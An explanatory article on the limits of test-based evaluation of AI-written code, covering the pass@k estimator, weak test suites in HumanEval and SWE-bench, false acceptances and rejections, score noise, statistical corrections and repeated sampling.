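# The limits of test-based evaluation of code: pass@k, missed edge cases and the cost of good tests

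## What does it mean to grade a program by running tests?

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs from instructions in ordinary English. To measure how well a model does this, researchers give it a fixed set of programming tasks, called a benchmark, and test its programs by running them on inputs chosen in advance and checking the results. For short, self-contained problems, they usually report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs sampled from the model passes every test. For changes to existing software, they report the resolve rate, the share of tasks on which the model's change passes every test. Mistakes in the tests can make either figure too high or too low.

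### The parts of a test

A test case is one input or scenario, together with a check on what the program does with it. A test suite is all the test cases that grade one task. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, split a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is right. The oracle is the hard part. In their example, a function that reports whether a year is a leap year returns "false" for 1900. That is correct, but you can only tell if you know that a century year is a leap year only when it is divisible by 400.

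An oracle is usually based on the specification, the statement of what the program should do, which in most benchmarks is a few sentences of English. A person can read the specification, work out the right answer for one input and write it down as the expected output. Or the benchmark's makers can supply a reference solution, a program they treat as correct, and compare its output with that of the program under test. The reference solution gives an answer for any input, which saves a lot of manual work, but its bugs and arbitrary choices become part of the grading standard. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. Software engineers call this the oracle problem.

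### A function with a bug in it

Take the specification "return the largest number in a list", and suppose a model writes this:

```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function keeps a running maximum and replaces it whenever it reaches a bigger number. The mistake is in the first line of the body, which sets the running maximum to 0.

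| Input | Right answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 2] | 3 | 3 |
| [5] | 5 | 5 |
| [-2, -1] | -1 | 0 |
| [ ] (empty list) | the specification leaves it open | 0 |

If the suite contains only [1, 3, 2] and [5], the function passes even though it is wrong, which is a false acceptance. The empty list can cause the opposite error, a false rejection. An empty list has no largest number, so a programmer could reasonably return 0, return a special "no value" marker, or stop with an error message. If the suite accepts only the error message, a program that returns the marker will fail, even if it handles every non-empty list correctly and violates nothing in the specification.

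Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but which error gets which name varies between papers. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), a false positive is a wrong submission that the tests mark as correct. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), on generating tests for competition problems, uses the same convention, in which a program is "positive" if it passes. In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta write from the perspective of engineers looking for bugs, so a test is "positive" when it fails, as a medical test is positive when it finds the disease. Their false positive is therefore a correct program that fails a test.

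The reversal also affects derived figures such as precision. In *HARDTESTGEN*, high precision means that few of the programs that pass are wrong, while for Harman and colleagues it means that few of the alarms are false. A reader who applies one paper's definition to the other's figure will misread it. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" are safer terms because they describe what happened to the program.

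### Why researchers stopped comparing text

Running programs is more trouble than comparing text, and for a long time researchers mostly measured how closely the text of a model's program matched a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a score from machine translation based on how many short runs of words two texts share.

But very different programs can behave alike. One correct solution to the largest-number task sets the running maximum to the first element and then loops through the rest. Another sorts the list and returns the last element. The two share almost no text, yet they return the same answer for every non-empty list. The faulty function above differs from the looping solution only in its starting value, so a text score would rank it far above the correct program that sorts.

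Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made this argument in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. To check the argument against data, they computed BLEU scores for programs that a version of Codex had written, then compared the scores of programs that passed the tests with the scores of those that failed. The two distributions overlapped heavily. A program that fails a sound test must behave differently from the reference solution on at least one input, so a high BLEU score did not guarantee the right behaviour.

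Text scores may put models in roughly the right order and still be a poor judge of any particular program. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.92 between pass@1 and CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU adapted to code, but also considerable overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions. The paper gives the example of a missing colon, which barely changes the score but stops a Python program from running.

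Another reason Chen and colleagues preferred execution is that human developers already judge code this way. Some teams write the tests before the program. Fewer do so consistently, but most teams will not add new code to a project until it passes its tests.

### Short functions: HumanEval

HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, set the pattern for benchmarks of short problems. The team wrote all 164 problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published exercises.

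Each problem consists of a function signature (the function's name and inputs), a docstring (a description in English, often with an example or two), a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The model receives the signature and docstring and writes the body of the function. The tests are hidden from the model while it works. A grading program then runs the finished function in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because nobody has checked whether the code is safe.

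Most of the checks compare the function's output with a written answer. When the answer is a decimal number, some allow a difference of up to a millionth. The grading program records each attempt as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". OpenAI warns in the instructions that some correct programs may fail if the computer is short of memory, so a correct program can be rejected even when the tests are fine.

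Much of the method's appeal is its speed. In a sample log from the same instructions, grading 32,800 programs, 200 for each problem, took about 16 minutes, and no human could read that many in a month.

In a copy of the problems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, the number of tests per problem varies widely around the average of 7.7. One problem asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. Its only test case repeats the example in the docstring.

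Problem 35 is the largest-number task itself. Its suite has two test cases. The list [1, 2, 3] must give 3, and a list of eleven numbers, some of them negative, must give 124. The docstring already shows both lists, with 123 where the test has 124. Both lists have a positive maximum, so a function that starts its running maximum at 0 passes, and HumanEval would count the problem as solved. Neither test uses an empty list or a list of only negative numbers. The reference solution is little help in deciding how to handle an empty list, because it starts by reading the first element and crashes when there isn't one. Nothing in the docstring suggests that its author meant the crash as the required behaviour.

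### Changes to real software: SWE-bench

Professional programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of work into a benchmark. On GitHub, users report a bug or request a feature by opening an "issue". A developer can then propose a change to resolve it by submitting a "pull request", which the project's maintainers merge if they accept it.

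Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, a sign that the developer had contributed tests for the fix. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after the fix. They discarded pull requests for which no test went from failing to passing, along with those that produced installation or runtime errors. This left 2,294 tasks.

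The model gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix. The codebase averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. The model must return a patch, a list of edits to the code. The developer's original patch, which serves as the reference solution, changes about 33 lines on average, so most of the difficulty can lie in finding the right place to edit.

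To grade the patch, software applies it to the codebase and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the reference patch is in place. They check whether the model has fixed the problem in the issue.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the reference patch. They check whether the model has broken anything else.

The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. As in HumanEval, the tests are hidden only in the sense that the model isn't shown them during the task. Both benchmarks are public, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models had been trained on at least some of the SWE-bench problems and solutions.

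In one of the tasks that Jimenez and colleagues examined, test-based grading worked well. The issue concerned Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, which formatted one kind of heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model SWE-Llama edited the right function, but its patch made the function behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests generates documentation with the setting off and compares the result with the expected text. That test failed, so the task was graded as unresolved. A reviewer who read the patch quickly might well have approved it, because the edit was in the right place and fixed the problem described in the issue.

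The median task has 51 regression tests, but only 40% of tasks have more than one fail-to-pass test. On the other 60%, a single test case decides whether the model has fixed the reported problem. That test comes from the same pull request as the reference patch. The test's author was checking that patch and had no reason to think about other fixes that people or language models might submit years later.

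Other benchmarks have still adopted the design. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists versions for Java and other languages, versions for issues that include images, and versions with longer and harder tasks, such as SWE-bench Pro.

### How much a pass proves

A failed test is more informative than a passed one. When the faulty function returns 0 for [-2, -1], this proves the function is wrong, because the specification covers that list and requires a different answer. A correct answer for [1, 3, 2] is only weak evidence that the function is right, because the test covers just one of infinitely many possible lists.

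The more likely a wrong program is to fail a test, the stronger the evidence from a pass. Harman and colleagues mention the extreme case of a test that asserts that true is true. Every program passes it, so passing it is no evidence that a program is correct. Adding test cases does not help by itself. A thousand more lists with positive maximums would miss the bug in the largest-number function, while the single list [-2, -1] exposes it, along with every other program that makes the same mistake.

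Even a suite that caught every wrong answer would not measure every quality of the code. Jimenez and colleagues concede that tests alone cannot guarantee reliable code, having found that code from language models is often less comprehensive, less efficient or harder to read than what people write. For testing behaviour, OpenAI describes the ideal as tests that fully verify the required functionality, do not depend on unimportant implementation details, and resist shortcuts. The suites for HumanEval's problem 35 and for many SWE-bench tasks fall far short of that ideal. Passing a suite is evidence that a program is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on the suite.

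## How is pass@k calculated, and what does it estimate?

Language models generate code partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@k accounts for this by estimating the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes its tests. A model's benchmark score is the average of these chances across all the problems.

Researchers allowed programs several attempts before Codex. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned pseudocode, a line-by-line description of a program in English, into C++. The system ranked its candidate programs by probability and tried them in that order on a few public tests. It submitted the first one that passed, which the researchers then graded on hidden tests. They reported a "success rate at B", the share of programs solved within B tries. It was about 25% with one try and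 44.7% with 100.

Chen and colleagues credit this work with the pass@k metric, but their version leaves out the ranking and the public tests. The k programs are random samples, and every one is run on the hidden tests, so nobody has to pick the right one.

### The estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to generate k programs for each problem and count the problems on which at least one passes. This is noisy, because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated n programs per problem, with n larger than k (they used 200 samples for values of k up to 100). They counted the c programs that passed and computed

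pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain only failures, and one minus the fraction is the share that contain at least one pass.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for a problem, three of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five programs from the ten, and 21 of those groups contain only failing programs. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

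The "plug-in" formula is a shortcut that treats the observed pass rate as the success rate of each attempt. Three of the ten programs passed, so the rate is 0.3. Five attempts then all fail with probability 0.7^5, which gives a pass@5 of 0.832. This is equivalent to drawing five programs from the ten with replacement, so the same failed program can be drawn several times in one group.

If the model's true success rate is 0.3, the plug-in estimate of 0.832 is correct for this batch and the group-based estimate of 0.917 is too high. But nobody knows the true rate, and another batch of ten from the same model might contain one pass or five. The plug-in estimate falls to 0.410 with one pass but rises only to 0.969 with five, so its errors don't cancel. Over all the batches this model could produce, the plug-in estimate averages 0.760, while the group-based estimate averages exactly 0.832.

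Chen and colleagues found that some of the shortfall remained even when n was more than five times k. Because it shrinks as n grows, a lab using the shortcut could raise its score just by drawing more samples from the same model.

The group-based estimator is unbiased. Let p be the probability that one sample passes. Samples are independent, so the k samples in any group all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is the true pass@k for that problem. The estimator averages over all the groups, and their overlap doesn't affect the expected value of the average, so the estimator's expected value is also 1 − (1 − p)^k.

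Chen and colleagues prove this using the identity C(n, c) × C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, c), which lets them take (1 − p)^k outside the sum over possible values of c. The remaining sum adds the probabilities of all possible results of n − k coin flips, so it equals 1.

Averaging over groups also reduces the noise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an exact formula for the estimator's variance. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 5, the formula implies a standard error of about 0.21 on a single problem. Drawing only five samples and recording whether any of them passes gives a standard error of 0.37.

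One practical difficulty is that the numbers get huge. C(200, 100) has 59 digits. Most of the factors cancel, though, and Chen and colleagues' code multiplies what is left one term at a time. An equivalent function is:

```python
def pass_at_k(n, c, k):
    if n - c < k:
        return 1.0
    all_fail = 1.0
    for i in range(n - c + 1, n + 1):
        all_fail *= 1 - k / i
    return 1 - all_fail
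```

For the example above, the loop multiplies 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10 to get 1/12, which is 21/252 again. The check at the top handles problems with fewer than k failures, where every group of k must contain a pass.

### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@10

Two models can both score 50% at pass@1 but have very different pass@10 scores. One might always solve half of the problems and never solve the others, so its pass@k would be 50% for every k. The other might have a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its pass@10 would be 99.9%. With a single sample per problem, both models solve about half of the problems, and adding more problems to the benchmark won't tell them apart.

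Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that when we know only how many problems had each number of passes, n samples per problem generally determine pass@k only for k up to n. Any figure for a larger k depends on an assumption about how success rates vary between problems. They took public data with 10,000 attempts per problem and worked out what 16 attempts could have shown about k = 1,000. The highest failure rate consistent with the data was 1.5 times the lowest in the best of their four cases, and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. OpenAI's grading program for HumanEval leaves out pass@k when there are fewer than k samples.

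Codex itself shows the effect of uneven difficulty. In 2021 its largest version, with 12 billion parameters, scored 28.8% on HumanEval at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. If every problem had been equally hard, a model with a 28.8% chance per attempt would have reached about 97% at k = 10. Chen and colleagues print three problems on which one sample from this model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Those probabilities imply very different curves:

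| Chance per sample | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |

At large k, most of the remaining differences come from problems like the one in the last row, which are also the hardest to measure. Even with 200 samples, there is a 37% chance that none passes. The estimate for that problem is then 0 for every k, even though the model may still be able to solve it. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual estimate of its standard error is also 0.

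### Temperature

The best temperature for a model also depends on k. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. At a low temperature it mostly picks the most likely next piece of text, and at a higher one its programs vary more. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Variety helps with 100 attempts because only one program has to pass. When Chen and colleagues plotted both scores against model size, they used a different temperature for each score. A pass@1 and a pass@100 from the same paper may therefore describe the model under different settings.

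A low temperature isn't always best for a single attempt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, models that run commands and edit files over many steps. The tests used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had screened. With one set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview resolved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Another model, Devstral-2, showed no detectable difference between temperatures 0.2 and 0.

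### Which k to report

Pass@1 fits a user who takes the first program the model writes, while pass@k with a large k fits one who can look through many programs and recognise a right one. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to having someone who already knows the hidden tests choose the best of the k samples.

Few users have tests that can pick out a correct sample, and without them much of the benefit of generating many samples disappears. Codex-S, a fine-tuned version of Codex, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample. For 77.5% of the problems, at least one of 100 samples passed. But when the researchers chose one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the program with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved only 44.5%.

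Filtering programs with a few visible tests can help a lot more. On the introductory problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems, Codex passed 4.1% of the time on a single try. It then generated 1,000 programs per problem, and only those that passed the three examples in the problem statement were kept. A single program from that filtered set passed 22.8% of the time, slightly better than the 20.2% pass@100 without the filter.

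Pass@1 and pass@k can also show different amounts of progress. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training by reinforcement learning, using a benchmark of business tasks, such as changing bookings and processing refunds, from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Pass@1 rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in all five business areas, but the two versions had almost the same pass@20. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes do. Pass@20 alone would have missed this improvement, while the rise in pass@1 could be mistaken for an ability to do many new tasks.

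### Pass^k, partial credit and the resolve rate

One success in twenty attempts isn't much use if a program runs unattended. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. If c of n attempts pass, its estimator is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k attempts that contain only passes. With three passes in ten, pass@2 is 0.533 and pass^2 is 0.067. The two metrics are equal at k = 1, but pass@k rises with k while pass^k falls.

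The gap can be very large. The coding results here come from Bjarnason and colleagues and the business results from Li and colleagues:

| Model and tasks | k | pass@1 | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 20 | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

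On the same business tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% at pass@1 and 47.5% at pass^20, which requires all twenty attempts to succeed. It led Qwen3.8-27B by about 15 points at pass@1 and about 37 points at pass^20.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen share of the k attempts to pass. Setting the share to 100% gives pass^k, and setting it low enough that one pass suffices gives pass@k.

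All these metrics assume that the attempts are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) works out what happens when they share a hidden condition. Suppose an agent always succeeds unless a server it needs is down, which happens on half of all days. Its average success rate is 50%. Five independent attempts at that rate would all succeed about 3% of the time, but five attempts on the same day all succeed half the time. The chance of at least one success in those same-day attempts is also 50%, compared with 97% if they were independent. Li and colleagues reset the database before each attempt to keep the attempts separate.

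A related metric, the fraction of tests passed, gives partial credit to wrong programs. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* reported it because so few programs passed every test. Chen and colleagues avoided it, understandably, since the faulty largest-number function would score 67% by passing two of the three tests [1, 3, 2], [5] and [-2, -1]. Scores with partial credit can also vary widely between runs. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, three runs from the same starting state scored between 0 and 0.679.

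Putting test counts into the pass@k formula is a mistake, because the formula applies to independent attempts at a problem, not to several tests of one program. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives the example of two programs that each pass 40% of their tests, one with 4 out of 10 and the other with 2 out of 5. If n is the number of tests and c the number passed, "pass@5" is 0.976 for the first program and 1 for the second, even though both programs are failures.

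If an agent makes one attempt at each SWE-bench task, its resolve rate estimates pass@1 with n = 1. If the agent is run several times, the average of its resolve rates equals the pass@1 estimator.

### How noisy are the scores?

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of twelve agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The resolve rates of a configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change the output. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 on the same task began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and resolved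 the task.

At the noise level typical of these experiments, an agent would need about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement. A leaderboard gain of two or three points from a single run may well be luck.

More runs make the score on a particular benchmark more precise. They don't make the benchmark a larger sample of programming problems. Milletarì and Kundu separate these two sources of error. For M problems with N attempts each, the variance of the average pass rate is

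(variance of true success rates between problems + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M.

Raising N, the number of attempts per problem, shrinks only the p(1 − p) part of the variance. In a simulation with 20 problems and 20 attempts each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate problems gave 2.5 points, which is far too small. The difference matters if you want to claim that one model is better at programming in general, but much less if you only want to claim that it did better on these 20 problems.

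*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged researchers to report this kind of uncertainty. The standard method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that this method usually gives error bars that are much too small for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems, such as HumanEval, which has 164.

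### Proposals to replace pass@k

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the success rate on each problem. The method initially assumes that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so after c passes in n attempts the estimate is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Three passes in ten attempts give an estimate of 0.333, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The paper averages these estimates over the benchmark, reports an interval around the average, and advises against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap.

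They tested this on eleven models and four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 attempts per problem. On one set, the Bayesian ranking reached its final order after about 44 attempts on average, compared with about 70 for pass@k. On two others, the pass@k rankings often did not settle.

This is good evidence that pass@k is an inefficient way to rank models by average success rate, but weaker evidence against using it for other purposes, because the final order in the experiment was itself a ranking by average success rate. That ranking always matches the Bayesian one when the starting assumption is uniform. A user who can check eight programs may have good reason to prefer a model that ranks lower on that list.

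There is some disagreement about whether pass@k is noisy. *MaP* (2025), a paper on evaluating models during training, recommends it as a more stable measure than a single run. I think the disagreement is mostly about what pass@k is compared with.

*MaP* compares using many samples with using one, while Hariri and colleagues compare metrics that use the same number of samples. More samples make any of these scores more stable, but for a fixed number of samples n, pass@k becomes erratic as k approaches n, because there are few distinct groups of k samples to average over. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends an n of at least two to four times k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples for k = 100, which is at the bottom of that range.

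### What c counts

The group-based estimator, the Bayesian estimate and the error bars all use c, the number of programs that pass the tests, and treat those programs as correct. If a model answered HumanEval's problem 35 with the faulty largest-number function 200 times out of 200, c would be 200 and the estimated pass@k would be 1 for every k, even though every program was wrong. Another thousand such samples would only make the estimate look more certain.

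## What do wrong test verdicts do to a pass@k score?

How much wrong verdicts distort a pass@k score depends on how often the tests are wrong, how good the model is and how many attempts it gets.

A simple error model makes this precise. For one problem and one language model, let

- p be the chance that a sampled program is correct,
- f be the chance that the tests accept a program, given that it is wrong,
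- r be the chance that the tests reject a program, given that it is correct.

A sample can pass by being correct and escaping false rejection, which has probability p(1 − r), or by being wrong and slipping through, which has probability (1 − p)f. The observed pass rate is the sum:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f.

If the samples are independent, the observed pass@k on the problem is 1 − (1 − q)^k, while the true value is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The values of p, f and r in the examples below are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

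### Inflation grows with k

Suppose a model never solves a certain problem, but 2% of its wrong programs pass the tests. Its observed pass@1 is 2%, only slightly above the true value of 0. With 100 attempts, the chance that at least one program passes is 1 − 0.98^100, so its observed pass@100 is about 87%, although the true value is still 0.

The table adds two of the success rates that Chen and colleagues reported for Codex, 0.005 and 0.17. Its values are again based on the assumption that the tests accept 2% of wrong programs. Each cell gives the true value, then the observed one.

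| Chance that a sample is correct | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0%, 2% | 0%, 18% | 0%, 87% |
| 0.005 | 0.5%, 2.5% | 4.9%, 22% | 39%, 92% |
| 0.17 | 17%, 19% | 84%, 87% | both nearly 100% |

At large k, nearly all of the inflation comes from problems the model rarely or never solves, because it would pass the easier ones anyway. A benchmark whose tests occasionally accept wrong code can therefore give a badly misleading pass@100 even when its pass@1 is reasonable.

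*Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), a paper on image generators, describes the same build-up and proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least two of the k samples pass. In the first row of the table, this rule would lower the false 87% to 60%. It helps less when one mistake is common, since a model that often writes the same wrong program will soon pass twice. HumanEval's suite for the largest-number problem accepts the faulty function every time, so the paper overrates code tests when it treats them, unlike its image checks, as free of false acceptances.

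### How many of the passing programs are wrong?

If tests accept 10% of wrong programs and never reject a correct one, the less often a model is right, the larger the share of its passing programs that are wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, 1,000 samples contain 600 correct programs and 400 wrong ones, and 40 of the wrong ones pass. About 6% of the passing programs are then wrong. If the model is right only 10% of the time, 90 of its 900 wrong programs pass alongside 100 correct ones, so about 47% of the passing programs are wrong.

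"10% of wrong programs pass" and "10% of passing programs are wrong" are therefore different claims, but they are easy to confuse because papers use "false positive rate" for both. The two rates can move in opposite directions as models improve.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, estimated f on HumanEval for 17 models, using the verdicts of HumanEval+, a version with many more tests, as the truth. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, the strongest of the 17. The rank correlation between f and pass@1 was 0.97, probably because a weak model's wrong programs often fail on any input, while a strong model's mistakes tend to show up only on unusual ones.

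Iyengar presents this as a replication of *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). But that paper's main result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, which was *lower* for stronger models. Both findings can be true if stronger models write far fewer wrong programs, even though each wrong program is more likely to pass. For example, if Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85%, then with Iyengar's values of f, about 12% of Vicuna's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of GPT-4o's.

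### When the better model scores lower

Test errors can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A is correct 60% of the time and the tests accept 10% of its wrong programs. Model B is correct 55% of the time, but its mistakes are subtler and the tests accept 30% of them. If the tests reject no correct programs, A's observed pass rate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 64% and B's is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 68.5%, so the worse model scores 4.5 points higher.

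On a single problem, this can happen only if f or r differs between the models. Rearranging the formula for q gives

q = f + p(1 − r − f),

so if both models face the same f and r, and the two add up to less than 1, the model with the higher p also has the higher q. Iyengar's measurements suggest that the example above is not typical, because the stronger model usually has the higher f.

Across several problems, however, the order of two models can reverse even when f is the same for both on every problem. For example, a benchmark might have two problems, where the tests for the first accept 80% of wrong programs and the tests for the second are always right. Model A is correct 90% of the time on the first problem and 10% on the second, for a true average of 50%. Model B is correct 50% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, for a true average of 45%. The observed averages are 54%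 for A and 65% for B, because A's advantage is on the first problem, where most wrong programs also pass.

### Random and systematic errors

The effect of false rejections depends on whether each new attempt has an independent chance of passing. If it does, enough attempts make up for the rejections. Suppose a model writes a correct program 30% of the time and the tests reject half of its correct programs at random. Its pass@1 falls from 30% to 15%, but its pass@10 falls only from 97% to 80%, and its pass@100 is nearly 100% either way.

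Extra samples don't help when a test rejects every natural correct solution. Then r is 1, the observed pass@k is 0 for every k, and only wrong programs could pass. Stroebl and colleagues found 28 such tasks in MBPP+, an extended version of the MBPP collection of short Python exercises. On each task, every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was a bug in the grading code, which raised an error when it compared very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues removed these tasks from their study; in a table of scores, each would have looked too hard for every model.

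*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports both kinds of error. In SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench whose tasks need changes to only one file, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could give different results for the same patch. These errors are random, so a second run may reverse them. In CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, 35 of 122 problems had tests that failed at least one solution the dataset lists as correct. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but their tests accept only one. A model can still pass by happening to produce the expected answer, so extra samples raise its pass@k score partly through luck.

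How much false acceptances inflate a pass@k score depends on how they are spread over the benchmark as well as on their average rate. Suppose a model solves none of 100 problems. If the tests for every problem accept 2% of its programs, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@100 is 87%. If instead the tests for two problems accept everything and the tests for the other 98 accept nothing, the average false acceptance rate is still 2%, but the model's pass@1 and pass@100 are both 2%.

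### Can the score be corrected?

If f and r are known, solving the formula for p gives the true success rate:

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f).

For model A above, this gives (0.64 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.60, the correct value. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the diagnostic test makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for benchmarks in which a language model grades the answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same error model.

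Estimating f and r is hard because you need a sample of programs whose correctness you know from a better check than the tests, such as a much larger suite or careful human review. Few benchmarks include such a sample. You also can't easily reuse rates measured on another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that doing so assumes the grader makes errors at the same rate for every model, and on HumanEval that assumption is badly wrong. An observed pass rate of 64% corrects to 63% with Vicuna-7B's false acceptance rate and to 48% with GPT-4o's.

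The correction also magnifies errors in the observed pass rate when its denominator, 1 − r − f, is small. Statisticians call this denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect tests and 0 for tests that accept right and wrong programs equally often. If f is 0.3 and r is 0.4, J is 0.3, and a 3-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected one.

For pass@k, the correction has to be applied to each problem separately, since both success rates and test errors vary between problems. With few samples, it can produce impossible values. For example, a problem with no passes in ten attempts and an f of 0.1 gets a corrected success rate of −11%. Improving the test suite is usually more practical than refining the correction.

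### Sampling until something passes

A system can also use tests to choose a program for the user. It generates programs until one passes, then submits that one. If the tests are reliable, this turns a high pass@k into a high success rate.

In 2024, repeated sampling looked like a cheap way to get strong results from weak models. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in mathematics and competition programming, and up to 250 per task in SWE-bench Lite. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On CodeContests, the very small Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per task with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for about $11, while single attempts with Claude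 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

In these coding experiments, the same tests selected and graded the programs, so the 56% includes any wrong patches that passed. If the tests accepted only 0.5% of wrong patches, a task that the model could not solve would still have a 71% chance of counting as solved after 250 attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, selected those that passed the original tests, and checked the selected programs with the extended tests. The selected programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. These errors limit the accuracy that resampling can reach. If GPT-4o's first attempt is right more often than a weaker model's selected programs are, the weaker model can't match that accuracy, however many attempts it gets. This was true of several of the models they tested.

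Iyengar gives an exact formula for this ceiling. If the system submits a random passing program from N samples, the chance that it is correct is

[p(1 − r) / q] × [1 − (1 − q)^N].

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are correct, which does not change with N. The second is the observed pass@N. With p = 0.1, f = 0.1 and r = 0, unlimited sampling raises the observed pass@N to 100%, but only 53% of the submitted programs are correct.

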